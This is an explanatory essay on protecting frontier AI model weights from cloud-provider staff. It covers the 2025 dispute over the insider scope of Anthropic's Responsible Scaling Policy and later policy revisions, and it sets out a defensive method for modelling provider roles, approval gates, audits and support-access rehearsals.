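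Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only inference. A developer might train its model on ordinary servers, where the weights are unprotected in memory, and encrypt them for a TEE only after training. The two companies mention two solutions, which are to train inside a TEE or to harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards. Until the developer does one of these, its provider's staff may be able to reach the weights more easily through the training servers than through the TEE.

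Better accelerators will take time. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for chips that can deny the host access to their memory without help from a CPU. Its organisers want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and urge them to approach chip makers while new chips are still at the architecture stage, because developers can't influence a design after that.

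## Do AI developers' security commitments cover their compute partners' staff?

Until accelerators can block the host from accessing their memory, a developer's promise to protect its weights depends partly on people it does not employ. In November 2025, there was a public argument about whether Anthropic's promise covered these people, and Anthropic staff gave answers that were not fully consistent.

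### What Anthropic had promised

The promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. At the time, the policy required stronger protections as models became more capable. The relevant level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3, as a precaution.

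Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed the attackers:

- In scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope were state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

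A footnote to "internal employees" distinguished basic insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to "systems that process model weights", from sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders only. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the footnote removed many more people from the promise. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision.

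In the footnote, Anthropic did not specify whose insiders it meant. Elsewhere, the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. The ASL-3 report went further and stated that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including audit logs, access approvals and protections against insider threats. It also listed attacks on cloud providers among the supply-chain attacks Anthropic had considered, but it was less clear whether Anthropic had considered attacks by a partner.

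### Why Habryka thought Anthropic was breaking its promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, made the case against Anthropic there. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

1. The policy promises protection from corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is on sale in many AWS and Google Cloud regions, and had just become available through Microsoft. Its weights are therefore probably in a large number of ordinary data centres.
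3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter the access logs or direct a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice. Anthropic probably has no cameras in the building and no tamper-proof record of who entered.
4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the decrypted weights from a running machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had themselves described what it would take to prevent this, and most of it was not standard practice.
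5. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had not done what its policy promised, and he wanted readers to know how little they could rely on such policies. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

He also made a more serious charge, that Microsoft's weaker security might let many outside attackers reach Claude's weights. He said he was "really not confident" of this, and his only evidence was Microsoft's reputation and another commentator's concern. The main argument doesn't depend on this charge, because it would apply even to a provider with excellent defences against outsiders.

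### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka later reported that Clinton had sent another short reply, saying that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed Habryka's concerns.

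Clinton's first reply is evidence that Anthropic did not use a lower standard for the cloud. But it does not answer Habryka's point, because applying ASL-3 everywhere protects the weights only from the attackers ASL-3 covers. If ASL-3 does not cover a partner's executives, Anthropic could apply it perfectly in every data centre and still have no defence against them.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He thought it unlikely that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employed them.

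Habryka then pointed out that the footnote concerned access to *systems that process* weights, which would include a great many people in a data centre. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy was worded differently. He counted partner employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, as in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the decision wasn't his and he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

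This concession changed the argument because, if most of a partner's staff are in scope, the May 2025 exclusion does not excuse Anthropic. Anthropic's compliance then depends on whether those staff could get the weights.

### Who counts as an insider?

The participants ended up with three readings of the word, and each draws the line through a partner's staff in a different place.

| Who is an "insider"? | Partner staff outside the promise | Partner staff the promise covers |
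|---|---|---|
| Only people who work for Anthropic (Habryka) | None, unless another exclusion applies | Everyone, including a team acting on an executive's orders |
| Anyone, at any company, who fits the footnote's wording | Everyone who has or can request access to machines that process weights | Staff with no route to those machines |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | The people, if any, whom Anthropic has authorised | Technicians and engineers who can reach the machines but have no permission to use the weights |

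Habryka guessed that the broad definition would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders. He and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100 from reading the policy. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that most sophisticated insiders would be Anthropic's own staff. Neither gave an actual count, and they were partly discussing different groups of people.

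The policy's wording favours Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May 2025 change by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which would be an odd way to describe the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka also reported that the 5 to 15 people he consulted agreed with him, as did Claude and Google's Gemini model, but this is weaker evidence because he chose whom to ask and how to put the question. He put the chance that a neutral judge would side with him at about 75%.

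Karnofsky's broader meaning of "insider" is still normal in security. He cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defines an insider by authorised access or knowledge and gives vendors and repair staff as examples alongside employees. RAND's 2024 report, which the policy lists among the guidance Anthropic should follow where appropriate, does not settle whether insiders include people who aren't employees. A commenter who searched it found that SL3 aims to reduce "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." means the term could include other people, but the commenter noted that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses insiders. RAND's requirements for physical security and confidential computing are more helpful, because they make sense whoever employs the people near the machines.

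The purpose of the policy supports Karnofsky's account, at least for the companies themselves. ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep dangerous models away from individuals and small groups who might build weapons, and Amazon would not start building such weapons if it stole Claude. Anthropic later described the related deployment standard as primarily about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". But a technician at a partner who copied the weights could sell them to anyone, so the same purpose gives Anthropic a reason to include partners' individual staff.

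Anthropic could also have relied on the exclusion for about ten very capable groups. Habryka rejected this because the attack would need neither state backing nor zero-days, and because so many organisations are as capable as Amazon and Google that a list including them could hardly be limited to ten. He may have rejected it too quickly, since Google has a team, Project Zero, that looks for zero-days, and three companies would fit on a list of ten. The policy's reason for the exclusion, that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm, also applies fairly well to a large technology company. But nobody at Anthropic appears to have made this argument.

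The ASL-3 report points to a fourth possibility. If partners must have their own protections against insider threats, then a partner's engineer is the partner's own insider, and the partner is responsible for stopping her. This is a sensible defence against a dishonest employee, but it doesn't help against the partner's leaders, because the people who run the insider-threat programme report to them.

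The policy let Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing it, decide what any unintentionally ambiguous wording meant. Anthropic could therefore adopt Karnofsky's reading without breaking its rules. It had also said that it would aim to clarify ambiguities in the next update. Habryka suggested, in order of preference, explicitly excluding major compute providers, using a word other than "insider" for the excluded group, or at least defining "insider".

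### Could a partner have taken the weights?

A commenter replied to Habryka that competently built clouds don't let staff get around access controls, even staff who can enter the data hall. He gave AWS's Nitro System as an example and cited NCC Group's review of it. Habryka answered that attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history, and that a "mildly sophisticated" team could read the weights from a typical machine while it was running Claude.

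The commenter was right that an AWS executive ordinarily cannot walk up to a Nitro server and log in, although Habryka had suggested that he probably could. But NCC Group did not examine physical security, and the commenter was arguing that AWS is secure against individual operators, while Habryka was describing an order from the top of the company. There is also little to learn about Google or Microsoft from Nitro, which the commenter presented as typical of any well-run cloud.

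Habryka probably made the physical attack sound too easy. The 2025 interposer attacks targeted memory modules on the motherboard, but accelerators usually have their fastest memory in the same package as the chip, where it is much harder to tap. A team would do better to steal a key, or to copy the weights from the main processor's memory before they reach the accelerators.

However, a provider could change the hypervisor secretly more easily than it could open its machines. Its leaders could do this without a team of spies in the data hall, but they would need the staff who approve such changes to cooperate, and any of those people could refuse or tell somebody. Habryka's conclusion is therefore more plausible than the argument he prefers for it.

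Anthropic's June 2025 design also supports Habryka, since it still relied on the compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor. Anthropic might have arranged something better with its partners by November, but Clinton said he couldn't discuss the partners. Another commenter suggested that the weights might run inside trusted execution environments, and pointed out that the compute providers also run classified clouds for the US government. This shows they can build highly secure data centres, but Habryka's point was that Claude is sold from their ordinary ones.

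A partner acting as a company could therefore probably have obtained Claude's weights in 2025. It is much less certain that a few of its employees could have done so without their leaders' help. Karnofsky placed those employees in scope, and the public evidence does not show that Anthropic broke its promise to protect the weights from them.

### Would a partner have tried?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He gave no data for either figure, so both are best read as a well-informed person's guesses. No such attempt has become public since, but a successful one might well have stayed secret.

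He also sketched how an attempt could become rational. Suppose that 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing the weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. If V is the company's value and L is the share of it that the company would lose if caught, theft pays on average when

0.10 × 0.30 × V > 0.10 × L × V,

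that is, when L is below 30%. Habryka thought a company could survive getting caught, perhaps by blaming someone else.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, objected on Twitter that companies don't make decisions this way. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives could go to prison, and the damage to Microsoft would be permanent. He thought there was roughly zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests with less to gain.

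The Volkswagen case shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, but Habryka's estimate leaves out deterrents specific to cloud companies. Stealing Anthropic's weights would lose them the trust of every other customer with secrets on their machines and put Anthropic's huge spending commitments at risk. Those that have invested in Anthropic would also be stealing from a company they partly own. For these reasons, the chance of an attempt seems lower than 6% a year, though a race in which the leading model was worth far more could change that.

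Habryka fairly answered all arguments about the likelihood of an attack by saying that the policy promised protection from certain groups, whether or not they were motivated to attack, and that it would be strange to promise protection from corporate espionage but exclude the competitors with the best access. The word "most" in "most attackers" allows Anthropic some exceptions, but a reader would hardly expect them to include the companies that hold its weights.

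### What the policy says now

Karnofsky said that he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording, and that including so much detail had probably been a mistake. The next version, 3.0, was a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, and it cut detail more than it clarified the wording. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, does not list the attackers in scope or define basic and sophisticated insiders. It also no longer includes the requirement to document how models in a partner's environment will meet the standard.

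In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The specifics may change, but Anthropic promises measures at least as robust. The ASL-3 report required equivalent controls from partners, so this promise arguably keeps that requirement in place. It is still unclear whether the protections extend to threats from the partners themselves.

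The recommendations are stricter for more capable models. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". The company here is the developer, and the recommendation doesn't mention the chief executive of a company that hosts the weights.

Anthropic also recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon all joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow this recommendation without defending its weights against any of them. That may be a reasonable use of limited resources, but it would replace a technical barrier with trust in rules that do not yet exist.

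The policy creates two ways to examine partners. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures and how well they work. But Anthropic may remove details from the public version to protect information about the organisations it works with or to honour contracts with them, though it must note each removal. An outsider would need those details to examine the partners.

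Outside reviewers can see nearly everything in these reports, but a full outside review is required only when a report is significantly redacted and covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. In other cases, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company, can request one. To resolve Habryka's dispute, a reviewer could ask to see how Anthropic assesses the risk from its partners' leadership, then say publicly, without revealing the contracts, whether the answer was convincing.

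A developer, investor or regulator reading the 2026 policy would find no explicit promise that Anthropic's weights are safe from its compute partners. The older policy didn't clearly include that promise either. The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to less, so it is harder to violate than the older one, which was specific enough for Habryka to argue that Anthropic had violated it.

### Other developers and the law

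Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging other AI companies to adopt "somewhat similar standards", and the same question arises for each of them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security targets on RAND's levels, so it inherits RAND's loose use of "insider". This matters less for Google because it runs its models mostly in its own data centres, where the technicians and hypervisor engineers are its own employees and therefore insiders under any definition. OpenAI, like Anthropic, rents much of its computing from other companies. A general promise by OpenAI to secure its weights, or by Meta for any models it runs on rented machines, would leave it unclear whether the host's staff were covered, unless the promise named them.

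California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't use the word "insider", but a partner's engineer must be either internal or external, so a developer can't exclude her by disputing definitions. The law requires developers to describe their approach but doesn't set a level of security they must reach. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document, so its RSP doesn't show whether it complies.

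The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering compute partners. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". If the developer rents its machines, that infrastructure belongs to the compute partner, so the developer needs the partner's cooperation to meet the duty. A developer that wants to inspect the building would have to get that right by contract, because the Act does not grant it.

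Other laws apply to compute partners directly. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks, including through access controls and staff security. It protects the services as a whole and has no special rule for model weights. Trade-secret law would apply to any employee or executive who stole them, as it did to Linwei Ding at Google. That law may well be the strongest deterrent against the theft Habryka described, but prosecutors can act only if somebody discovers the theft, and a conviction would not get the weights back.

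## How can a developer model and limit its trust in a provider?

Because the law mostly acts after a theft, a developer has to work out beforehand which of a provider's staff could take its weights. It can do this by adding those staff to its access graph by hand. Several tools and research models can help, but none appears to include the provider's teams by default.

### What existing tools and models include

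SpecterOps also makes BloodHound, a program that stores and searches attack graphs. According to SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview*, BloodHound accepts custom nodes and edges for any system, so a developer can create a node called "provider storage engineer". *OpenGraph Graph Theory* explains that every edge has to point in the direction of access or attack, because the search follows the arrows. If the developer drew the edge from the bucket to the engineer, the search would miss the engineer's route to the bucket.

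SpecterOps warns that BloodHound's path search also ignores custom edges unless the developer supplies a schema that marks them as traversable. Without the schema, a developer would see the provider's engineers in the graph but find no path from them to the weights.

Each step in a BloodHound path depends only on the one before it. Stealing weights from storage takes both an encrypted copy and the use of a key, which a single chain of steps can't express. The Meta Attack Language (MAL), a framework for building threat models, can represent both requirements. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) explains that an attacker can take an "and" step only after completing every step leading to it, while an "or" step needs just one of them. A model can also include defences that block steps and a probability distribution for the time each step takes. A version called AWSLang covers Amazon's cloud, but a developer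 should check whether it includes Amazon's own staff before building on it.

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its closest entry, *Trusted Relationship* (2018, last updated in May 2026), covers attackers who get in through a contractor, reseller or service provider. One of its examples is the Russian group APT29, which compromised cloud and IT companies to reach their customers. But the advice mostly concerns outsiders who log in to the victim's systems. It recommends multi-factor authentication for their accounts and monitoring for logins followed by unusual privileges. A provider's engineer who reads memory from the host never logs in to the customer's account, so neither measure would stop or detect her. The *Trusted Relationship* entry in AWS's threat catalogue repeats the wording about partners and resellers.

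MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has adapted ATT&CK for rented infrastructure. Its threat model, *Defending IaaS*, includes 373 of the 510 entries it considered, but covers only "Customer Managed" components and gives no likelihoods. In *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (2026), the centre linked more than 200 security controls from an industry list to the attacks they help to stop. This mapping should be more useful for assessing a provider, but *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope* excludes management controls based on an organisation's own policies and procedures. The excluded controls could include many of the rules that restrain provider staff, such as those on who may approve access.

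Some academic models include the provider's machines. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes a graph by Sun and colleagues with separate layers for virtual servers, the images they start from, and the hosts they run on. It can reveal "stealthy bridges" between these layers that a customer's own attack graph would miss. Sun and colleagues then turned the graph into a Bayesian network, which estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each node. *ThreatPro* (2022) reviews similar work, including a model that estimates the chance of advanced attackers infiltrating a cloud. Alhebaishi, Wang and Singha (2018) noted that nobody had systematically applied such models to concrete cloud infrastructure, and set out to do so. The 2023 survey describes Sun and colleagues' model mainly in terms of software vulnerabilities, so a developer would still have to add the provider's engineers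 who have access without exploiting a vulnerability.

Work on malicious insiders has the opposite limitation, because it includes staff but often treats them as one group. *The Greater The Power, The More Dangerous The Abuse* (2022) defines a cloud insider as someone who works for the host, has privileged access and uses the cloud's services. The Academic Cloud Computing Threat Patterns catalog lists the whole problem as a single threat, *Malicious Insider In Cloud Infrastructure*. A developer needs more detail, since a storage engineer and a host engineer can reach different things.

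The TREsPASS model, used in *How to Generate Security Cameras* (2015), is probably the best precedent for modelling data-hall staff. It puts places, networks, people and objects in one graph. An analyst chooses an asset and an attacker, and the software finds which reachable steps would let the attacker break the policy protecting the asset. In one example, an employee wants a document from a locker in the manager's office on the same floor. A technician who wants access to a server in a data hall presents much the same problem.

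### Nodes, labels and dates

A developer can use one of these tools or, for a small graph, a spreadsheet. The graph should have one node for each provider role at each host. A single node for "AWS" would hide the differences between teams, and a node for every employee would be impractical because the provider is unlikely to supply a list of names. For each role, the developer should record roughly how many people hold it, who employs them, who manages them, and which sign-in system grants their access.

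The provider may not answer all of these questions. In 2013, *Security Issues on Cloud Computing* said that customers often couldn't learn how providers hired staff, monitored them or gave them access. If a provider won't describe a restraint, the developer should draw the edge as though the restraint didn't exist.

Every other edge gets a label for what restrains the person, along with the evidence and its date:

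| Label | When it applies | Example | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by attested design | The system gives the role no way in, and the developer can check a signed measurement of that system | Host engineer → memory of a TEE | The latest attestation; the date of the chip's last security update |
| Gated by the customer | Access waits for the developer's consent | Azure support engineer → virtual server | Microsoft's documentation, with the date; the last rehearsal |
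| Gated by the provider | Access waits for someone else at the provider | Google infrastructure engineer → command line on a production machine | Google's description; an audit report and the period it covers |
| Logged only | The role can act alone but leaves a record | Google engineer with an outage tool → customer data | A recent log entry |
| Promised in a contract | The provider has promised that the role has no access, and the developer can't check | AWS engineer → memory of a Nitro server | Service Terms, May 2026; NCC Group's review, May 2023 |

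The cautious label in the last row seems right until the developer can check AWS's claim on the machine it is using. The developer can't do that today because AWS's attestation doesn't cover the hypervisor. AWS does, however, have better evidence for its claim than most providers have for their promises.

Exceptions should have their own edges in the access graph. For example, a support engineer who normally waits for Lockbox approval but can skip it in an emergency should have two edges, one gated by the customer and the other by the provider.

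*Dealing with Rogue Virtual Machines in a Cloud Services Environment* (Colbert and Batten, 2011) describes three threats from hosting staff, who may copy or move virtual machines as a normal part of their work. It proposes an accountability system that would detect such attacks and identify the culprit. An edge that is "logged only" can offer this kind of accountability, which should deter some people, but the weights could be gone before anyone reads the log.

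The dates matter because providers change their services and documentation, as Microsoft did with its Entra approver role. New research can also suddenly invalidate a label. For example, when researchers extracted the secret behind AMD's Milan attestation keys, every edge that relied on those keys should have lost the label "prevented by attested design".

### Which roles are enough to steal the weights?

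In words, the earlier formula (C ∩ K) ∪ M means that a thief needs

(encrypted copy AND use of the key) OR host memory.

The developer can use this condition to find every smallest sufficient set, meaning a group of provider roles that could get the weights together but would fail if any one of them dropped out. In this invented example, the provider has six relevant roles:

- A storage engineer can copy the encrypted checkpoints.
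- A key-service engineer can make the provider's KMS decrypt the data key.
- A host engineer can log in to the machine beneath the inference server.
- The update team can put a change into the hypervisor if its members act together.
- A technician can open the machine.
- A duty manager can declare an emergency, which lets engineers skip the customer's approval.

The developer encrypts its checkpoints before uploading them, so the storage service never needs the key. The table lists the smallest sufficient sets under four configurations, with each set in braces.

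| Set-up | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Provider KMS | {host engineer}, {update team}, {technician}, {storage engineer, key-service engineer} |
| Provider KMS with approvals on | {update team}, {technician}, {host engineer, duty manager}, {storage engineer, key-service engineer, duty manager} |
| External key, without approvals | {host engineer}, {update team}, {technician} |
| TEE with attested key release | {technician, host engineer}, {technician, update team} |

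With approvals turned on, the host engineer needs the duty manager's help unless someone at the developer approves her request by mistake. If engineers can declare emergencies themselves, she no longer needs the duty manager, and the sets are the same as without approvals. A developer should therefore ask who can declare an emergency.

An external key removes only the pair of storage engineer and key-service engineer from the table, and only if the developer's servers contact its key manager directly. If requests pass through the provider's KMS, as they do with AWS's external key stores, a key-service engineer might still intercept the data key, which would keep the pair in the table.

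With a TEE, no single role is enough to obtain the weights. The remaining pairs of roles come from attacks like TEE.fail, which requires both physical access and control of the host. Whoever controls the host can also copy the encrypted weights on their way into the TEE, so the pair doesn't need a storage engineer. This row assumes that the TEE also protects the accelerators and the links between them, and that the key service accepts only machines on a list. Without that list, a storage engineer who could forge an attestation could obtain the weights alone.

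The example leaves out provider administrators who can copy or reconfigure the developer's servers. One of them could probably reach the weights alone in every set-up except the TEE, where an altered copy should fail attestation. The chip maker and the developer's build team also belong in the full graph, but they aren't provider roles.

### What invented probabilities can show

Suppose each role has a 1% chance per year that somebody in it does their part of a theft, and that the roles act independently. These figures, like all the probabilities below, are invented. The annual chance of a theft is then:

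- Provider KMS: 1 − 0.99³ × (1 − 0.01²), or about 2.98%
- Provider KMS with approvals on: about 2.00%
- External key: 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%
- TEE: 0.01 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 0.02%

The external key seems to add almost no protection here, because three roles can each read the host's memory without it. Now suppose the host allows no logins, and the update team and the technician each have only a 0.001% chance of stealing the weights. With the provider's KMS, the total chance of theft is about 0.012%, mostly from the storage engineer and the key-service engineer acting together. An external key reduces the total to about 0.002%. An external key therefore helps a developer much more if the developer restricts access to the host first.

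Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the technician and the host engineer each have a 1% chance and act independently, the chance that both take part is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But one event could also compromise both roles, for example an executive's order or a break-in at the sign-in system that gives both their access. If such a shared cause has a 0.1% chance, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.11%.

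About 91% of this total comes from the shared cause. Halving each person's chance of misconduct would reduce the total only to about 0.10%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.06%. Once a provider has split the jobs, the developer should focus on what the two teams still share, such as managers, sign-in systems and update tools. The Entra flaw and the signing key that Storm-0558 stole both affected shared sign-in systems.

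A thief needs to steal the weights from only one provider, so if three providers each hold them and each has an independent 0.11% chance of a theft, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0011)³, or about 0.33%.

None of these figures measures the real risk, because nobody has the data to estimate the inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Neither leak is known to have involved a cloud provider's staff.

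Expert judgement doesn't supply annual probabilities either. RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, physical access and vendors with access to information. Each score, from 1 to 5, estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" instead of a mathematical average. The experts disagreed most about areas such as physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which cover much of what provider staff could do. Converting a score into an annual percentage would imply more precision than the experts claimed.

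The arithmetic is still useful for comparing designs if the developer tries several sets of inputs. The TEE has the lowest figure with either set of inputs above, so its ranking doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but the ranking holds only if the TEE works. If a new flaw let a host engineer read the TEE's memory, she would become a sufficient set by herself, and the developer would have to redo the calculation.

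### Contract terms and audits

A contract can replace some of the graph's unknown restraints with promises. Besides seeking a promise like AWS's Nitro clause for every copy of its weights, a developer should ask its provider to:

- report any emergency access to its servers within a fixed time
- delete memory dumps when a support case closes
- give notice before weakening a control that the developer relies on
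- name the outside companies whose staff can reach its machines.

Negotiating these terms takes lawyers and bargaining power. A customer as large as Anthropic presumably has both, but a small developer usually has to accept the standard terms. Even a favorable contract doesn't show that the provider's staff follow it, and a developer can't sue over a breach it doesn't discover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can have difficulty verifying how a provider restricts its operators.

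Audits provide some independent evidence. A SOC 2 report contains an outside accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months. Microsoft relies on SOC 2 audits to validate its controls on staff access.

Because auditors usually test samples, they can easily miss a single theft. Suppose a provider's engineers use emergency access 1,000 times in a year, once to steal something, and the auditor examines 25 cases at random. The chance that the sample includes the theft is 2.5%, and even then the auditor might mistake it for ordinary work.

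Passing an audit doesn't show which attacks would fail, either. *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors* describes how the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worked with MITRE's centre to map its list of controls to real attack techniques. A developer could use that mapping to decide what to ask the auditor, but would have to add questions about the policies the mapping leaves out.

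A contractual right to audit would be more useful than a general report, because the developer's auditor could check every recorded access to the developer's own resources instead of a sample from all customers. The developer would have to pay for the audit. The provider would have to spend staff time on it and protect other customers' information, so it might accept only an independent firm as the auditor. An auditor can't find an access that left no record, but one with enough technical skill could examine whether such access was possible.

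### Fewer people and fewer sites

A developer can also ask the provider to let fewer people near the machines it uses. The most developed form of this is the sovereign cloud, which providers build for customers with strict rules about who controls their data. AWS runs a separate European Sovereign Cloud and has said that only staff who live in the EU will operate it. A large developer might instead negotiate for a small, vetted team at ordinary sites.

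If 200 people hold a role and each has a 0.005% chance per year of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)²⁰⁰, or about 1%. With 20 people it is about 0.1%. If both the technicians and the host engineers went from 200 people to 20, the chance of independent thieves in both roles would fall from 0.01% to 0.0001%. But the total, including the shared cause, would fall only from 0.11% to about 0.10%. Reducing the number of people in a role therefore helps most where one person is enough to carry out the theft.

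Vetting also works best alongside a technical control. *Advanced Personnel Vetting Techniques in Critical Multi-Tennant Hosted Computing Environments* (2013) mentions a police database whose security requirements included background checks on employees with access and encryption of all the data. A background check at hiring can't rule out a bribe or a threat years later, but encryption limits what the employee could take.

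A smaller team makes repairs slower, particularly at night and during holidays, and probably raises the price. A restricted region may also offer fewer services and capabilities. AWS warns that these may differ in its European Sovereign Cloud, so a developer should check that the accelerators and attestation it needs are available there.

A staffing rule can't show that the remaining employees are honest, and it may not show who directs their work, as the case of Microsoft's digital escorts demonstrated. A provider's global teams may also write the software that a restricted region runs. The developer should ask where the update team works, because that team is a sufficient set by itself in three of the four set-ups.

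Keeping weights at fewer sites can reduce the risk more directly. In the invented example, going from three providers to one reduces the chance of theft from 0.33% to 0.11%. Removing the weights from two of one provider's three regions would probably help less. Many technicians would lose access, but the remaining region would still have the same executives, sign-in system and update team.

Limiting the number of sites is expensive for a developer that needs more accelerators than any one company can supply. It also means slower responses for distant users, more disruption from a single outage, and a weaker negotiating position when contracts are renewed. A compromise is to keep the most dangerous model at one or two well-guarded sites and put less capable models everywhere else. The developer can then inspect those few sites more thoroughly, though having fewer sites doesn't show that they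 are secure.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware that would itself enforce custody of the weights. It argues that such hardware could greatly reduce the ways to attack the weights and help countries verify one another's commitments about how they deploy models. If the hardware worked, the number of sites would matter much less. It is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet justify removing any edges from the access graph.

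### Rehearsing a support request

A developer can test approval gates and access logs before a real fault occurs. It should use a server that resembles its inference servers but holds random numbers instead of weights, and arrange the exercise with the provider's account team so that engineers don't neglect a real emergency. On Azure, a rehearsal could go like this:

1. The developer writes down who should receive the approval request, how soon, and which records should appear.
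2. It opens a support ticket about a fault that the engineer can't diagnose without access to the server.
3. It denies the first request and checks that the engineer gets no access.
4. It leaves a second request unanswered and checks that it expires after four days.
5. It arranges for a third request to arrive at night. This tests whether an approver with an active role is available.
6. It approves that request, compares its own records with Microsoft's, and asks the provider to confirm that it has deleted any memory dump.

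At step 6, the developer's staff need to know which logs to check. Microsoft has removed the request history from the Lockbox page, so they would find requests about a subscription in that subscription's activity log and requests about the whole directory in the Entra audit log. On Google Cloud, they would look for a matching Access Transparency entry and check whether its stated reason and case number are correct.

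A rehearsal takes a few days of staff time and a rented server, which usually doesn't need expensive accelerators. It can reveal mundane problems, such as an approver who has left the company or a notice that goes to an unread mailbox.

Even if 20 rehearsals all produce the expected log entry, the system may miss some accesses. A system that logs only 86% of such accesses would have about a 5% chance of logging all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rehearsals also test only engineers who follow the normal process, so they can't show whether someone on the update team could read the server's memory without triggering the gate.

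The emergency route is harder to rehearse because only the provider can declare an emergency. A developer could negotiate a yearly exercise in which the duty manager declares a pretend emergency on the test server and an engineer uses the resulting access. The developer would learn whether it is notified and how long the notice takes to arrive. It could then judge from that delay whether an automatic shutdown would be fast enough to stop someone copying the weights.
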